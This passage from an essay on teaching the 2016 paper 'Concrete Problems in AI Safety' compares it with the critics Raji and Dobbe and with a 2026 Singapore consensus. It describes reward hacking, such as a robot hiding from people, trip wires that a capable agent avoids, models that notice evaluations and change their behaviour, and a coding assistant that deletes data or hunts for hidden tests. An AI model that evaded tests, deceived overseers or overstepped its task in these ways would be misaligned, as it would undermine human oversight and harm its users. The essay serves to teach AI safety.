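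The paper does contain hints of the darker cases. In the first description of reward hacking, the robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. Later, Amodei and colleagues note that if a person is part of how an agent gets its reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In the conclusion, they write that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge but worth preparing for. Each of these hints takes only a sentence or two, so a first-time reader could easily miss them.

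The passage on "trip wires" has aged best. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting a weakness that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and stopping the agent if it did. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, deliberately avoid it and do harm in less obvious ways. This is a common problem in 2026. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour accordingly. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a company that tests models. Because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo did not consider its results reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

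A teacher might also defend the paper as a first step, since a sceptic who would walk out of a lecture on AI takeover may well accept the example of a cleaning robot. This only works if the teacher follows the paper with a second step. The Finnish data scientist read it on its own and saw nothing to worry about.

### Crashes, a cancer tool and the people around them

Critics who study AI as part of society have a different complaint. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) found real cases for three of the original paper's five problems and asked whether its vocabulary explained what had gone wrong. They posted the work in January 2024 but cite nothing newer than 2020, so none of their cases involves a chatbot.

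For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In May 2016, six weeks before the paper came out, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because its software could not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to identify her as a pedestrian because she was not on a crossing. Both companies were using cars on public roads to collect data for better software, a form of exploration that put other people's lives at risk.

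The US National Transportation Safety Board did not put most of the blame on the software in either case. Uber had someone in the car to take over, but that person was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their operators' behavior but rarely did, so investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could have overridden the system, but had come to rely on it and did not react in time. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features existed but people failed to use them properly.

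The paper is more relevant to the Tesla case than this suggests. Amodei and colleagues warned that people may be unable to supervise an agent's risky actions because it acts too fast for them to judge. But they offered no help with the Uber case, where managers needed to do their jobs properly.

On side effects, Raji and Dobbe argue that harm often comes from decisions people made knowingly. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued for exposing subscribers' private viewing records. Companies that build face recognition collect millions of faces, and others pay low wages to workers who label disturbing images. Teaching an agent to avoid knocking over vases, an example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", would not prevent these harms. Amodei and colleagues might answer that they had set privacy aside as a separate topic. Raji and Dobbe contend that drawing the line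 there makes the developer's intentions the standard and assumes those intentions were good.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer adviser that IBM built for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the system from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, which are easier to obtain but are only a stand-in for what doctors actually know. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease, and IBM's Watson system would not change its advice on so few cases. This example illustrates the weakness of the stand-in well, but it can't be why the hospital gave up on the tool, because the article Raji and Dobbe cite for that decision dates from 2017.

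Two critics picked a handful of cases to make a point, so those cases can't show what share of AI accidents start with institutions. But newer work supports the critics. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons from past disasters in other technologies and recommends senior safety staff, incentives for employees who find fault, and honest reviews after near misses. It says these measures can improve safety but never solve it. Casper and colleagues, who write about technical research, say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives for companies to use them.

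A course can teach both views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on AI ethics focused more on injustice and present harms, while papers on AI safety focused more on future risks. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They also warn that hostility between the camps puts newcomers off, which is a good reason for a teacher to introduce the disagreement early and calmly. Raji and Dobbe's paper suits that purpose because it is short and challenges the 2016 text almost problem by problem.

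### What ten years have added

The most dated assumption in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is that systems which only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential to cause harm. Amodei and colleagues worried more about machines that control things directly. If Casper and colleagues are right about the suicides linked to chatbots, chatbots have since done serious harm with words alone. The paper's examples are nearly all robots and game-playing agents, though Amodei and colleagues said that these were not the only kinds of AI that mattered.

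The table compares its coverage with the priorities in the Singapore document.

| Topic | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking and side effects | Two of the five problems | Together, under defining what a system is for |
| Scalable oversight | One of the five | Under control, with new doubts about AI overseers |
| Distributional shift | One of the five | Under robustness, mostly against attackers |
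| Safe exploration | One of the five | No heading; sandboxing and gradual trials |
| Misuse | One question near the end | A leading priority, especially cyber attacks, biological weapons and sexual images |
| Transparency | One question near the end | Interpretability, and whether a model's written reasoning is honest |
| Models that recognise tests | A remark about trip wires | A leading priority |
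| Models anyone can download | Not covered | A section of its own |
| Many AI agents together | Touched on under side effects | A section of its own |
| Loss of control | Set aside as an extreme scenario | A section of its own |
| Society's ability to cope | One question about policy | One of four main parts |

Misuse and transparency now take up a large part of the field. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives each a single question and references that are too old to help much, so a student can't learn either subject from it.

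The Singapore document also leaves out policy research and AI systems built for one narrow purpose, such as a robot that only cleans offices. It would make a poor first reading because it names dozens of research topics, gives most of them a paragraph, and has no example like the vase to help a beginner. The lack of such examples is the best argument for keeping some of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

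### What to assign in 2026

Several curricula have already made the paper optional. A teacher who wants to use it could assign about five pages that make sense without the rest.

- The list near the start that takes the robot through all five problems fills less than a page and needs no mathematics.
- The passage on penalising changes to the environment lets a class propose a rule and watch it fail.
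- The causes of reward hacking go well with the later paragraph on trip wires, and together they lead naturally to coding models.
- The opening of the section on safe exploration asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers.

Teachers can save the section on distributional shift for students who know some statistics, along with the technical proposals on scalable oversight, which concern agents that see their reward only occasionally. The first paragraph of the scalable oversight section is enough to explain the original problem, as long as the teacher adds that supervisors today may be unable to judge the work however much time and money they spend.

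Students most urgently need an additional reading on why the stakes might be high. Carlsmith's talk to a university audience, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), begins with what he considers the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. Students also need a recent case of a model deceiving people, such as the GitHub incident. The sections of the Singapore document on misuse, downloadable models and AIs that recognise tests would fill the largest gaps in scope, and Raji and Dobbe would add discussion of the managers, drivers and regulators.

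A good exercise for the first class is to rewrite the paper's robot examples for a coding assistant. The vase becomes a customer database that the assistant deletes because it was in the way. The robot switching off its vision becomes the assistant searching for the hidden tests. The busy office manager becomes a programmer who has to approve ten thousand lines of code by Friday, the wet mop becomes an untried command on a live server, and the unfamiliar office becomes a project in a language the assistant has rarely seen. Students who can do this have understood the paper. The instructor can then ask them which failures would get worse if the assistant knew someone was watching.
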